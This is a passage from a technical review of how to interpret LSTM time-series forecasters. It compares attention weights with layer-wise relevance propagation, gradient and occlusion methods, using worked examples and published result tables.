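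The last step addresses the mixing of variables within a hidden state, but not of times. If the hidden state at 10 a.m. contains a reading from 8 a.m., the map still assigns its weight to the 10 a.m. inputs.

Schockaert and colleagues first tested the maps on artificial data with a known lag. Series A changed at random, series B was one tenth of A's value three hours earlier, series C was half of B, and series D was constant. The model had to forecast B three hours ahead from the other series. They report that the model correctly gave more attention to two past changes in A and little to D.

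However, their own formulas give a different answer:

$$B(t) = 0.1\,A(t-3\,\text{h}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B(t+3\,\text{h}) = 0.1\,A(t)$$

The current value of A completely determines the forecast, and earlier changes in A matter only through their effect on that value. The current reading enters the model through the current hidden state, which has no attention weight, so the temporal attention map can't show the one input the task requires. The model may still have used earlier readings, since A changes little from one minute to the next and the hidden states just before the forecast contain almost the same information. Schockaert and colleagues could have checked this by altering the highlighted stretches of A and rerunning the model. The low attention on D is a weak test because D is constant and can't help predict anything that varies.

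For the real furnace, they trained the model on ten months of data from 48 process measurements. The maps agreed with relations that engineers already knew, which makes them plausible, and the forecast error was 12% lower than that of a plain LSTM over a month of test data. Neither result shows whether the model used the measurements that the maps highlighted.

Gangopadhyay, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attention for Multivariate Time Series Prediction and Interpretation*, also validated their weights against domain knowledge, but first corrected a fault in earlier designs such as DA-RNN. DA-RNN weights its input series at each step using their values over the whole window, including later ones, so its hidden state for 10 a.m. can contain information from 3 p.m. even though the encoder only runs forwards. Gangopadhyay and colleagues moved the weighting of variables into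 the decoder, so that each encoder state depends only on readings up to its own time. Those states still mix each reading with earlier ones, because they come from two stacked LSTM layers.

### Whether the forecaster needs attention

Sarkar and Chu, in *A Comparative Study of LSTM Efficiency vs. Transformer Power*, compared four LSTM encoder-decoder designs from machine translation on forecasting tasks. Two of the designs used attention, with scores computed in several ways. They describe the attention layer as selecting relevant hidden states across all time steps, but they evaluated it only by forecast accuracy and did not plot or interpret the weights.

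Their results are still relevant to interpretation, because Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to some text classifiers on the grounds that the task didn't require attention. The table compares two of the designs when each received the last 12 time steps. The design without attention gives the decoder the encoder's last hidden state at every step. The measure is root relative squared error, where lower is better and 1 is about as good as always forecasting the average.

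| Dataset | 3 steps ahead: no attention | 3 steps ahead: attention | 12 steps ahead: no attention | 12 steps ahead: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.205 | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.203 |
| Road traffic | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.503 | 0.510 |
| Electricity use | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.513 | 0.553 |
| Exchange rates | 0.948 | 0.597 | 1.158 | 0.467 |
| Beijing air pollution | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.119 | 0.100 |

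Attention made a large difference only for exchange rates. On electricity use, the model without attention was more accurate at both horizons, though attention helped when the models received only three past steps. Each figure averages only two runs, so the small differences may be noise. Still, someone who wants to interpret a traffic or electricity heatmap from such a model should first check whether equal weights would give much the same forecast.

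The choice of attention scoring function may also matter less for accuracy than Sarkar and Chu conclude. They call it critical, but when they repeated some experiments with differently scaled data, four scoring functions in the same design gave nearly identical errors. For traffic forecasts three steps ahead from three past steps, the errors ranged from 0.596 to 0.600. Models that forecast equally well can still distribute their attention differently, so it would be worth comparing the four models' heatmaps before interpreting any one of them.

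Information can also reach these models' predictions without passing through attention. Before each decoder step, the models combine the context vector with the previous value of the series, which has no attention weight of its own. The same problem arose with DA-RNN.

### Synthetic series with known causes

*Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Barić, Fumić and colleagues, 2021) tested four attention models, including DA-RNN and an LSTM variant called IMV-LSTM, on synthetic data, so the causes of each series were known. In some datasets, each series depended only on its own past. In others, one series drove all the rest, or the rules changed with the value of the first series.

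Most of the models forecast well but often gave the wrong interpretation. Only IMV-LSTM combined satisfactory forecasts with correct interpretations, so DA-RNN failed at one or both.

IMV-LSTM replaces the hidden vector of an ordinary LSTM with a matrix in which each row contains information from only one variable. This difference could explain its success. *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (2019), which introduced the model, points out that ordinary hidden states mix all the input variables, so attention to those states is a biased measure of any one variable's importance. Keeping the variables separate resembles Tutek and Šnajder's attempt to keep each hidden state close to its own word. However, each row still accumulates its variable's past, so IMV-LSTM is less helpful for identifying which hour mattered.

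A benchmark of this kind compares attention with the process that generated the data, but the trained model may make its forecasts differently. If one series is always half of another, a model can use either one. If it uses the series that the benchmark treats as irrelevant, attention to that series would be faithful, but the benchmark would count it as an error. The results of Barić and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against using attention to discover causes in the data than against using it to explain a model.

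### The attention peak and the demand peak

Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested a narrower interpretation, that the hour with the most attention shows when a model predicts the day's electricity demand will peak. Their model turns the past 168 hours of demand in Panama into an image, which a vision transformer, rather than an LSTM, summarises as a single vector. This vector then attends to the next 24 hours, each described by 12 weather values and three calendar values. The model forecasts all 24 hours together, using historical weather records as if they were perfect weather forecasts.

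The attention weights cover future inputs. Each day has one set of weights per attention head, and the researchers averaged these sets. An LSTM encoder-decoder instead computes a separate set of weights over past hidden states for each output. The results apply to LSTMs only by analogy, but the researchers tested the same practice of matching a peak in the weights to an event in the forecast.

The forecast peak fell on the same hour as the actual peak on 51.6% of the 31 days, and the attention peak never did. The forecast peak was closer to the actual peak on 27 days, and the attention peak was closer on two. The three hours around the actual peak received only 1.16 times as much attention as they would have under equal weights, and the three around the forecast peak received 1.11 times as much, so the mismatch wasn't just because the single highest weight is an unstable measure.

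The attention peak was not a useful guide to the demand peak, even though the weights had two properties that people often take as signs of a good explanation. Their pattern was stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between each day's weights and the overall average. They also responded to the inputs, becoming almost equal when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather values with their averages.

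They repeated the analysis with three models that differed only in their random starting values, using the 30 days available for all of them. The median error of the forecast peak was zero hours for each model, but that of the attention peak was 4.5, 6.0 and 1.0 hours. Someone who had trained only the third model might have concluded that attention tracks the peak fairly well. Disagreement between attention and the forecast was also not useful for predicting errors in the forecast peak, since its correlation with them was only 0.08.

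This experiment doesn't show that the most attended hours were unimportant to the forecast, because the researchers did not remove those hours and measure how the forecast changed. Weather can affect demand hours later, so attending to an hour well before the peak might help a model forecast it.

### Removing the most attended variables

The earlier masking test in *CVTA* does remove attention. In its forecasts of measurements such as blood chemistry and heart rate, masking the three most attended variables raised the error to about twenty times its ordinary level. Masking the three least attended variables hardly changed the error. This comparison is more informative than the rise alone.

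This test is still easy to pass. In one forecast of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the eight most attended variables received about 97% of the total weight. The least attended variables must have had weights close to zero, and setting such a weight to zero changes almost nothing, however important the variable is. Masking the top three variables in that example would remove 91% of the weight and multiply every remaining weight by about eleven, a drastic change to any model. A harder test would compare the attention ranking with another ranking, as Serrano and Smith did with gradients.

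*CVTA* attends across variables rather than time steps and has no LSTM. For each variable, it takes the latest value, the recent slope and the time since the last measurement. Each vector in the weighted average comes from one variable alone, so the mixing that makes LSTM attention hard to interpret doesn't arise.

Even so, these weights leave out a lot. The model calculates its forecast as

$$\hat y = x + \hat y_r + \hat y_s$$

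where $x$ is the latest value of the variable to be forecast, $\hat y_r$ comes from attention to recent values and $\hat y_s$ from attention to slopes. In the creatinine example, the latest value was 8.89 and the forecast was 9.34. Attention contributed only 0.37 and 0.08, so most of the forecast came from a reading that the model had simply carried forward.

The weights also don't depend on the values of the patient's readings. According to the model's equations, they depend on which variable the model is forecasting, how far ahead, which variables have been measured and how long ago. Two patients with the same measurement times would get identical weights, even if one had a dangerously high level of lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, and the other a normal one. *CVTA* nevertheless interprets the weights medically in a forecast for a patient with very high lactate, linking the largest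 weight, on bicarbonate, to the body's acid balance. The link is medically reasonable, but the weight can't be a response to this patient's high lactate.

### Why both results can be true

The *CVTA* experiment tests whether attention affects accuracy, while Akamatsu and Yamanaka test whether the attention peak marks a particular event. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model forecasts demand at 2 p.m. and 7 p.m. It first uses past demand to predict 900 megawatts for 2 p.m. and 1,000 for 7 p.m. It then takes an attention-weighted average of the temperatures at those two times and adds 10 megawatts to both forecasts for every degree that average is above 30°C.

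| | Weight on 2 p.m. (34°C) | Weight on 7 p.m. (28°C) | Average temperature | Forecast for 2 p.m. | Forecast for 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 32.8°C | 928 | 1,028 |
| 2 p.m. masked | 0 | 1 | 28.0°C | 880 | 980 |

Masking the most attended hour lowers both forecasts by 48 megawatts. If the original forecasts were accurate, the error rises sharply and the weights pass the masking test. But the peak is at 7 p.m. in both rows, because past demand determines its timing. The model does use 2 p.m. to forecast the *level* of demand, but it would be a mistake to read the weight on that hour as the predicted time of the peak.

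In LSTM forecasters too, if shuffling or masking the temporal attention weights increases the error, the weights matter to the forecast. But it would take a separate test to show that a spike in attention at 24 hours means the model copied yesterday's value, and another to show that a spike three hours back measures a furnace's reaction time.

### Removing the most attended past readings

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) tested whether attention identifies the past readings that a forecast depends on. They used MOMENT, a large pretrained Transformer, so this evidence also applies to LSTMs only indirectly. They ranked the last 128 readings by several methods, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the dataset average and measured how much the forecast changed at each of the next 72 steps. A method passed at a given step if the change was large enough and clearly larger than the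 change from replacing random or low-ranked readings.

The table gives the percentage of steps at which each method passed. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. TimeSHAP estimates importance by removing parts of the sequence in different combinations. Semantic flow, the paper's own method, uses changes in the model's internal state as the input window moves forward.

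| Dataset | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial monitoring | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Illness rates | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention did slightly worse than a random ranking on exchange rates and illness rates, but much better on weather, where it also beat integrated gradients. A second measure takes the average change in the forecast from removing high-ranked readings and subtracts the change from removing low-ranked ones. For attention, the result was negative on every dataset except illness rates, which means that removing the least attended readings changed the forecast more than removing the most attended ones.

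These are preliminary results for one model, and Li, Ravikiran and Gautam describe the attention baseline only as normalised attention weights. A large Transformer has many layers of attention, and combining them differently might have given better results. Replacing readings with an average can also create unrealistic inputs, though every method in the table was tested with the same replacements.

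Semantic flow scores each past reading with a running total of changes in the model's internal state, weighted by how recent they are. By the published formula, none of the terms can be negative, so the total can only stay level or grow along the time axis, and the method must rank the readings in the same order for every forecast. That order is presumably from newest to oldest, since the published map concentrates on recent readings. The method's success therefore suggests a simpler comparison, with a ranking by recency alone.

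If so, a fixed rule that recent readings matter most identified influential inputs better than attention did on all four datasets. The rule needs no attention layer and contains no information about an individual forecast. A temporal heatmap that highlights the last few hours, like the one for heating demand, should have to outperform this rule. With a 24-hour window, a forecaster can test this by replacing one hour at a time, rerunning the model 24 times and checking whether the attention weights predict the changes in the forecast better than recency does.

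## How relevance propagation works in an LSTM, and tests with known answers

An attention layer exists to mix hidden states, and it produces one number per input as a by-product. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that this is no reason to use those numbers as explanations. Most papers in the attention debate try to identify which inputs mattered most to a prediction, usually so that a developer can understand or improve the model. Methods such as gradient × input, occlusion and LRP were built for that purpose. They cover the whole computation from the inputs to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, after the encoder may have mixed the inputs. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could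 use them directly.

Attention weights take less computation than the alternatives, because the model has already computed them when it makes its prediction. But the difference is small. Many of the alternatives need only one extra backward pass, and computing a gradient takes one line of code in a common software library.

This is a good argument against using attention by default, but it doesn't show that any particular alternative is faithful. In Li and colleagues' test on a Transformer translator, gradient × input did far worse than attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding by Ding and colleagues that such methods recover word alignments better than attention does, but recovering alignments is more a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any one method and acknowledge that some have proved unreliable. They also warn that scoring each word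 separately explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out how words act together.

### The propagation rules

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for networks without recurrence, and Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended it to LSTMs. The backward pass starts from the value to be explained, such as a forecast or the score of one label before the softmax. That value is the relevance of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that feed it, and the amount it passes on should equal the amount it received. If every layer meets this conservation requirement, the relevance of the inputs adds up to the prediction:

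$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

Much of the arithmetic in an LSTM consists of weighted sums, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. For these, the epsilon rule divides the relevance of $z_j$ in proportion to what each input added:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

An input that feeds several units collects relevance from all of them. The small number $\epsilon$, often 0.001, keeps the denominator away from zero. It also absorbs some relevance when the terms nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs contribute 0.500 and −0.499, their sum is 0.001, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$ they together receive only half of the relevance.

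An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

Products need a different rule, because an LSTM repeatedly multiplies a gate by a signal, such as the old memory. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, which is the signal-take-all rule:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

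With these rules, relevance travels back through one LSTM step as follows. The "candidate" is the new material before the input gate scales it.

1. The hidden state is the output gate times the squashed memory, so all its relevance goes to the memory.
2. The memory is a sum of the surviving old memory and the admitted candidate. The epsilon rule divides the relevance between them in proportion to their values.
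3. The old memory's share goes to the previous step, and the forget gate gets nothing.
4. The candidate's share goes to the current input and the previous hidden state, again by the epsilon rule. The input gate gets nothing.

The backward pass repeats these steps until it reaches the start of the sequence. If an input consists of several numbers, such as a word vector, its relevance is the sum of their relevance values. The explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion reruns the model for every input.

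Biases complicate conservation because they contribute to the output but don't come from any input. For example, if a temperature forecast of 26°C is the sum of 0.6 from one input, 0.4 from another and a bias of 25, the epsilon rule assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to the inputs and the remaining 25 to the bias. Arras and colleagues also tried dividing the bias equally among the inputs, which restores full conservation. The inputs would then receive 13.1 and 12.9, which makes them look almost equally relevant. In their tests on film reviews, the fully conserving version did slightly worse, so they recommend leaving the biases' share of relevance with the biases. The relevance of the inputs therefore adds up to the prediction only approximately.

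### A two-step example

Take an LSTM with a single unit that reads two values. Its candidates are 0.8 and 0.2, and they depend only on the current reading. Both input gates are 0.5, the forget gate at the second step is 0.9 and the final output gate is 1. After the first step, the memory is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. After the second it is

$$0.9 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46$$

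The output is $\tanh(0.46) = 0.430$. LRP passes this value back to the memory unchanged and divides it in the ratio of 0.36 to 0.10:

$$R_1 = 0.430 \times \frac{0.36}{0.46} = 0.337, \qquad R_2 = 0.430 \times \frac{0.10}{0.46} = 0.093$$

The first reading receives more than three times as much relevance as the second, even though the LSTM has forgotten a tenth of the first.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derive the general formula for a cell of this kind. With the notation of the earlier LSTM equations, a candidate $g_t$ and an output $y$, it is

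$$R_t = \frac{y}{s_T} \left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\right) i_t \, g_t$$

A reading's relevance has the same sign as its candidate if the output and the final memory have the same sign, so LRP can mark a reading as lowering the output. Each forget gate below 1 shrinks the relevance of earlier readings, which is correct because it also shrinks their contribution to the memory. An LRP heatmap will therefore often assign more relevance to recent readings, so it needs to be compared with a simple recency ranking, just as an attention heatmap does.

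Suppose each candidate is the tanh of a weight times the reading, with no bias, and the gates don't depend on the readings. The table compares how three methods would score the two readings.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.337 | 0.093 | 0.430 |
| Occlusion (reading set to zero) | 0.330 | 0.085 | 0.415 |
| Gradient × input | 0.145 | 0.079 | 0.224 |

Gradient × input accounts for only about half of the output because it uses the slope of the tanh curve at the current point, which is only 0.36 where the output is 0.8. LRP in effect uses the ratio of the function's output to its input, which is 0.73. The curve flattens further as the reading gets stronger, so gradient × input can assign very little relevance to a reading that has pushed a unit close to its limit.

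The two methods also differ when a gate depends on the readings. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8, the product is 0.40. Gradient × input assigns 0.40 to the gate and 0.40 to the signal, for a total of 0.80, twice the product. Signal-take-all assigns 0.40 to the signal only. LRP and gradient × input are equivalent only with $\epsilon = 0$, in networks without gated products and with simpler activation functions than tanh, although some papers have described them as equivalent.

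### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs on arithmetic because the correct relevance of each input is known, unlike that of each word in a film review. Each input in a sequence has two slots. Two inputs carry a number in the first slot, and all the others carry a number in the second. The LSTM has to add the two numbers in the first slot, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore everything else. For 0.9 − 0.6, a good explanation should assign a relevance of 0.9 to the first number, −0.6 to the second and zero to the rest.

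Each LSTM had a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 models for each task and kept only those with a very small error. The test sequences had 13 or 14 inputs, longer than any in training, so a model almost certainly could not have got them right without using the correct two numbers.

The tests compared LRP with gradient × input, occlusion and contextual decomposition. Contextual decomposition, a method made for LSTMs, replaces the activation functions with linear approximations to split each hidden state into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part from everything else. The word's score is what its part of the last hidden state contributes to the output. The method has to repeat this calculation for each word.

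| Method | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.979 | −0.988 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.990 | −0.690 |
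| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.259 | −0.500 |

All four methods did almost perfectly on addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Order does matter in subtraction, so the LSTM has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. On subtraction, occlusion put about three quarters of its relevance on numbers that don't affect the correct answer, and contextual decomposition put about half of its relevance on them.

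Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the LSTMs were trained only on inputs with two numbers and behaved oddly when one was missing. Occlusion may still have correctly measured how the output changes when an input is removed, but that change was poor evidence of how the model had computed its original answer. For contextual decomposition, they suspect that saturated gates made the linear approximations inaccurate.

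Many of the attention experiments treated occlusion as the correct answer when testing other methods, and this result is a reason not to. It is weaker evidence for LRP, because gradient × input passed too, and the correct answer is a linear function of the two numbers, which is the easiest case for a gradient. Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also reports a more serious limitation, which is that the results of signal-take-all got worse when the LSTMs had more than one memory cell. The 2019 chapter doesn't give figures for this decline, but practical forecasters have many cells, so nobody should expect the near-perfect scores in the table from them.

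### Removing words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on a more realistic model, a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences that were at least ten words long.

If the model had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the highest relevance for the true class first, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they removed the words with the lowest relevance first. Those words should be evidence against the true class, so removing them should raise accuracy. The table shows the effects on a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words ranked by occlusion, measured as the change in the true class's probability.

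| Method | Highest relevance removed | Lowest relevance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, change in score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it ranks words by almost the same operation the test performs. LRP nearly matched it on the first test using a single backward pass. The gap between LRP and gradient × input is large, although the two were almost equal on subtraction. The differences among the top four methods in the first column are too small to interpret, since the standard deviations are as high as 16 points.

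LRP did only half as well as the best version of occlusion at finding words that count against the true class. One reason is that LRP explained the score of one class, whereas that class's probability depends on the scores of all five. A word can make "positive" less likely by raising the score of "very negative", without lowering the score of "positive". A forecasting model with a single numerical output doesn't have this problem.

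The squared gradient did worse than random in the second column because it is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly affect the model, such as "a" or "of", rather than to words that oppose the label. Arras and colleagues had found the same in 2017, when they removed up to five words by setting their vectors to zero. Attention weights have the same limitation because they are also never negative.

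The signs also help explain individual predictions. For pairs such as "never good" that the model labelled negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. For "very good", labelled very positive, both words supported the label, with averages of 1.1 for "very" and 4.5 for "good". Arras and colleagues excluded from these averages the negations and intensifiers that the model usually handled incorrectly.

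LRP can also help diagnose mistakes. The model misclassified "it never fails to engage us", a very positive sentence. LRP assigned strong relevance to "fails" and almost none to "never". The model correctly identified the negation in "never engages us", so Arras and colleagues conclude that "fails" had overshadowed "never" in the original sentence.

The 2017 experiments also give some evidence on whether LRP only favours the most recently read words. The model reads each sentence in both directions, so such a bias should make the total relevance about equally high at both ends. Relevance was nearly symmetric for neutral sentiment, but for the other classes most of it fell in the second half of the sentence. The researchers suggest that reviewers tend to put their strongest judgments there.

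### Choosing a rule for gates

Conservation alone can't justify signal-take-all, because other ways of dividing a product's relevance also conserve it. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* compares four ways. The table includes an example with a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, and the results of the arithmetic and first word-removal tests.

| Rule | Gate's share in the example | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers | Highest relevance removed |
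|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0% | 99.3% | 97 |
| In proportion to value | 500% | 15.0% | 15 |
| In proportion to size, ignoring signs | 56% | 15.1% | −1 |
| Half each | 50% | 42.3% | −3 |

Dividing by value is unstable when the gate and signal nearly cancel. In the example, the gate receives five times the product's relevance and the signal receives minus four times. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabiliser from 0.001 to 0.2 to use this rule on film reviews. The two rules in the bottom rows don't have this problem but still did no better than chance at finding important words, so instability isn't the whole explanation. On subtraction, dividing by value or size put about 15% of the relevance on the two correct numbers, which is what an even spread over 13 or 14 inputs would give.

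An explanation whose relevance values sum correctly to the prediction can therefore still be almost worthless. Checking the sum only tests the arithmetic of the backward pass, and doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Arras and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for signal-take-all. They approximate the relevance of a product with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A gate is never exactly zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate keeps its current value. The gate's first-order term contains the signal's value at that point, so it vanishes. With tanh, the signal's term doesn't equal the product. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 0.8, the term is 0.55 and the product is 0.40. The two are equal only if a simpler activation function replaces tanh. The expansion therefore supports giving the relevance to the signal,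 but the amount comes from the conservation requirement.

A more practical objection is that gates control what an LSTM remembers but receive no relevance. Arras and colleagues replied in 2017 that the gates have already had their effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product of gate and signal small, so the signal receives little relevance from the layer above. In the two-step example, the forget gate of 0.9 reduces the first reading's relevance.

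The reply explains why the signal's share has a sensible size, but not which input set the gate. Suppose the second reading in the example set the forget gate to 0.9, and a different reading would have set it to 0.1. With the gate at 0.1, the memory would have been 0.14 and the output 0.139 instead of 0.430. The second reading's largest effect was to keep the first reading in memory, but LRP gives the second reading only 0.093, which comes from its own candidate value.

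*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* contains a case where this matters. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which count only if it has already picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from a record of the agent's moves. It stored in its memory that the agent had the moneybag, then used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. Dividing by value and dividing equally both gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it.

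The published evidence consists of individual game records. This LSTM was also unusual because it had no forget or output gates and its candidates were always positive, so a gate and a candidate could never cancel. That probably explains why dividing relevance according to value worked here after failing on standard LSTMs. But the problem can also affect standard LSTMs. Arras and colleagues suggest that signal-take-all got worse with more memory cells because the gates had started to encode the numbers themselves.

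In a heating forecaster, a public holiday might similarly determine whether yesterday's demand stays in memory. LRP would then assign relevance to yesterday's demand but could assign little or none to the holiday. A low relevance value is therefore weaker evidence that an input doesn't matter than a high value is that it does. Changing the holiday marker and rerunning the model would test whether the holiday matters, although the arithmetic results show that such a change can also disrupt a model's predictions.

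Arras and colleagues propose LSTMs that are easier to explain, for example with the forget gate fixed at 1 so that relevance does not fade over time. They expect these simpler networks to need more memory cells for some tasks. Using one means replacing the existing model, as with the remedies for attention.

### An evaluation from outside the group

Müller and Samek co-wrote both the 2015 paper that introduced LRP and the three papers by Arras and colleagues. This overlap makes evaluations by other groups more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers published the moneybag failure themselves. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), at LMU Munich, provide an outside evaluation in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They tested LRP with signal-take-all on five kinds of network, including LSTMs, using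 two tasks that need no human judgements of relevance.

Each hybrid document consists of random fragments of newsgroup posts or of restaurant and business reviews, joined together. If the network labels a hybrid document as a post about electronics, the strongest evidence for that label should normally be in a fragment from an electronics post. An explanation counts as a hit if its highest-scoring word comes from a fragment with the predicted label.

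In the other task, an LSTM reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural, which LSTMs can do with more than 99% accuracy in English. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb has to agree with "link", although "editor" is closer. When the prediction is correct, an explanation scores a hit if its top word is the subject. Poerner and colleagues also counted how often the top word was any noun with the predicted grammatical number, whether or not the prediction was correct.

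Poerner and colleagues compared LRP with several gradient methods, occlusion and other ways of removing words, and DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but explains the difference between the predictions for the actual input and a reference input. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across the experiments. LIMSSE, which the researchers had developed themselves, was the best method on hybrid documents. It runs the network on 3,000 short extracts from the text and fits a linear model to the results, so it takes far more computation than LRP's single backward pass.

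This is good support for LRP because Poerner and colleagues had no stake in its success, and the grammar task requires the network to connect distant words. But both tasks score only the top-ranked word, so a method could pass while getting every sign and every other word's share of the relevance wrong. They also cannot establish that the network used the expected word. It might have recognised a plural from "if any" in "few if any events in history" without relying on "events".

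One of their examples shows why they preferred these tests to human judgement. LRP marked the surname "Kolstad" as evidence that a post was about electronics, but a human annotator did not. The name appears 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network could well have learned to use it. A test based on human annotations would have counted this probably faithful explanation as a mistake.

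Poerner and colleagues also tested cell decomposition, a different method from contextual decomposition. It credits each step with how much that step changes the output that survives to the end. In the two-step example, it gives 0.345 and 0.085, while LRP gives 0.337 and 0.093. Both pairs add up to 0.430. The difference is small here, but neither division is uniquely correct.

These studies support LRP over several gradient methods and, in the subtraction task, over occlusion. None of them compared LRP with attention weights on the same predictions, so they don't measure how much a user would gain by replacing an attention heatmap with LRP.

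### Relevance along a path

A relevance value for each input can't express how inputs act together, which was one of Bastings and Filippova's concerns. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, address it by assigning relevance to paths. A path contains one unit from each layer, from an input to the output. If $n_l$ is the unit in layer $l$ and $L$ is the output layer, the path's relevance is a product of shares:

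$$R(n_0, \ldots, n_L) = R(n_L) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)$$

Each factor $R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)$ is the share of a unit's relevance that an LRP rule passes to one of the units below it. The relevances of all paths add up to 1. In the two-step example, the path from the first reading through the old memory has a relevance of $0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78$, and the path from the second reading has 0.22.

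As in ordinary LRP, an input's relevance is the sum of the relevance of all paths that pass through it. The joint relevance of two units includes only the paths that pass through both. In a forecasting model, the joint relevance of the 10 a.m. reading and the 8 p.m. hidden state would be the share of the forecast that came from that reading by way of that state. This would measure the mixing that makes attention weights over hidden states hard to interpret.

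In a second paper, on networks that process events between people or countries, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) work out the calculation for an LSTM. They unroll the network so that each time step becomes a group of layers, then treat each LSTM cell as a module with its own shares. The shares for gates are adjustable but usually set to zero, as in signal-take-all. Every path through a gate then has zero relevance, so joint relevance would still miss the connection between the moneybag and the coins, which is the kind of interaction the method should find.

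Xiong and colleagues use the LSTM only as a worked example. Their experiments use graph networks with gated recurrent units as memories, so the results apply to LSTMs only by analogy. In one experiment, a network predicted who would catch a disease in a simulated population of 500 people. They scored each method on whether the contacts it ranked highest formed a chain from an initially infected person to the person the prediction was about. Their version of LRP scored 0.844, compared with 0.352 for occlusion and 0.125 for gradient × input.

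Even so, the relevance of single contacts sometimes failed to identify the whole chain. In one case, it marked two of the three contacts in the true chain as supporting the prediction and the third as opposing it. When the researchers calculated joint relevance for sets of three contacts, the true chain ranked first.

In another experiment, a neural network had to detect groups of malicious users in simulated social networks, some of which contained two such groups. In those cases, occlusion tended to miss both, because removing part of one group may not change the prediction when the other is enough for a positive answer. LRP identified both. Occlusion could fail in the same way on a forecaster when two past readings contain the same information.

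On a real dataset of 468,558 political events, LRP did better than gradient × input when the researchers removed the highest-ranked events, but slightly worse when they started with no events and added the highest-ranked ones. LRP took about 20 minutes to explain a prediction on this dataset and gradient × input took about five, while occlusion would have taken about 325 days.

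## Relevance propagation in models that also have attention

LRP can also pass relevance through an attention layer, so researchers can compare attention weights with relevance for the same output. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison in a Chinese-English translator built like the model of Bahdanau and colleagues. The translator's recurrent layers use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have two gates and no separate memory cell, so the results apply to LSTMs only by analogy.

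### Attention and relevance in a Chinese-English translator

Ding and colleagues wanted to know how much each word contributed to any vector inside the translator. They give each element of the vector a relevance equal to its own value, then propagate that relevance backwards until it reaches the words. For each output word, they explain three vectors:

1. The context vector. Its relevance goes only to source words.
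2. The decoder state. The decoder computes it from the context vector, its own previous state and the previous output word, so the relevance goes to source words and earlier output words.
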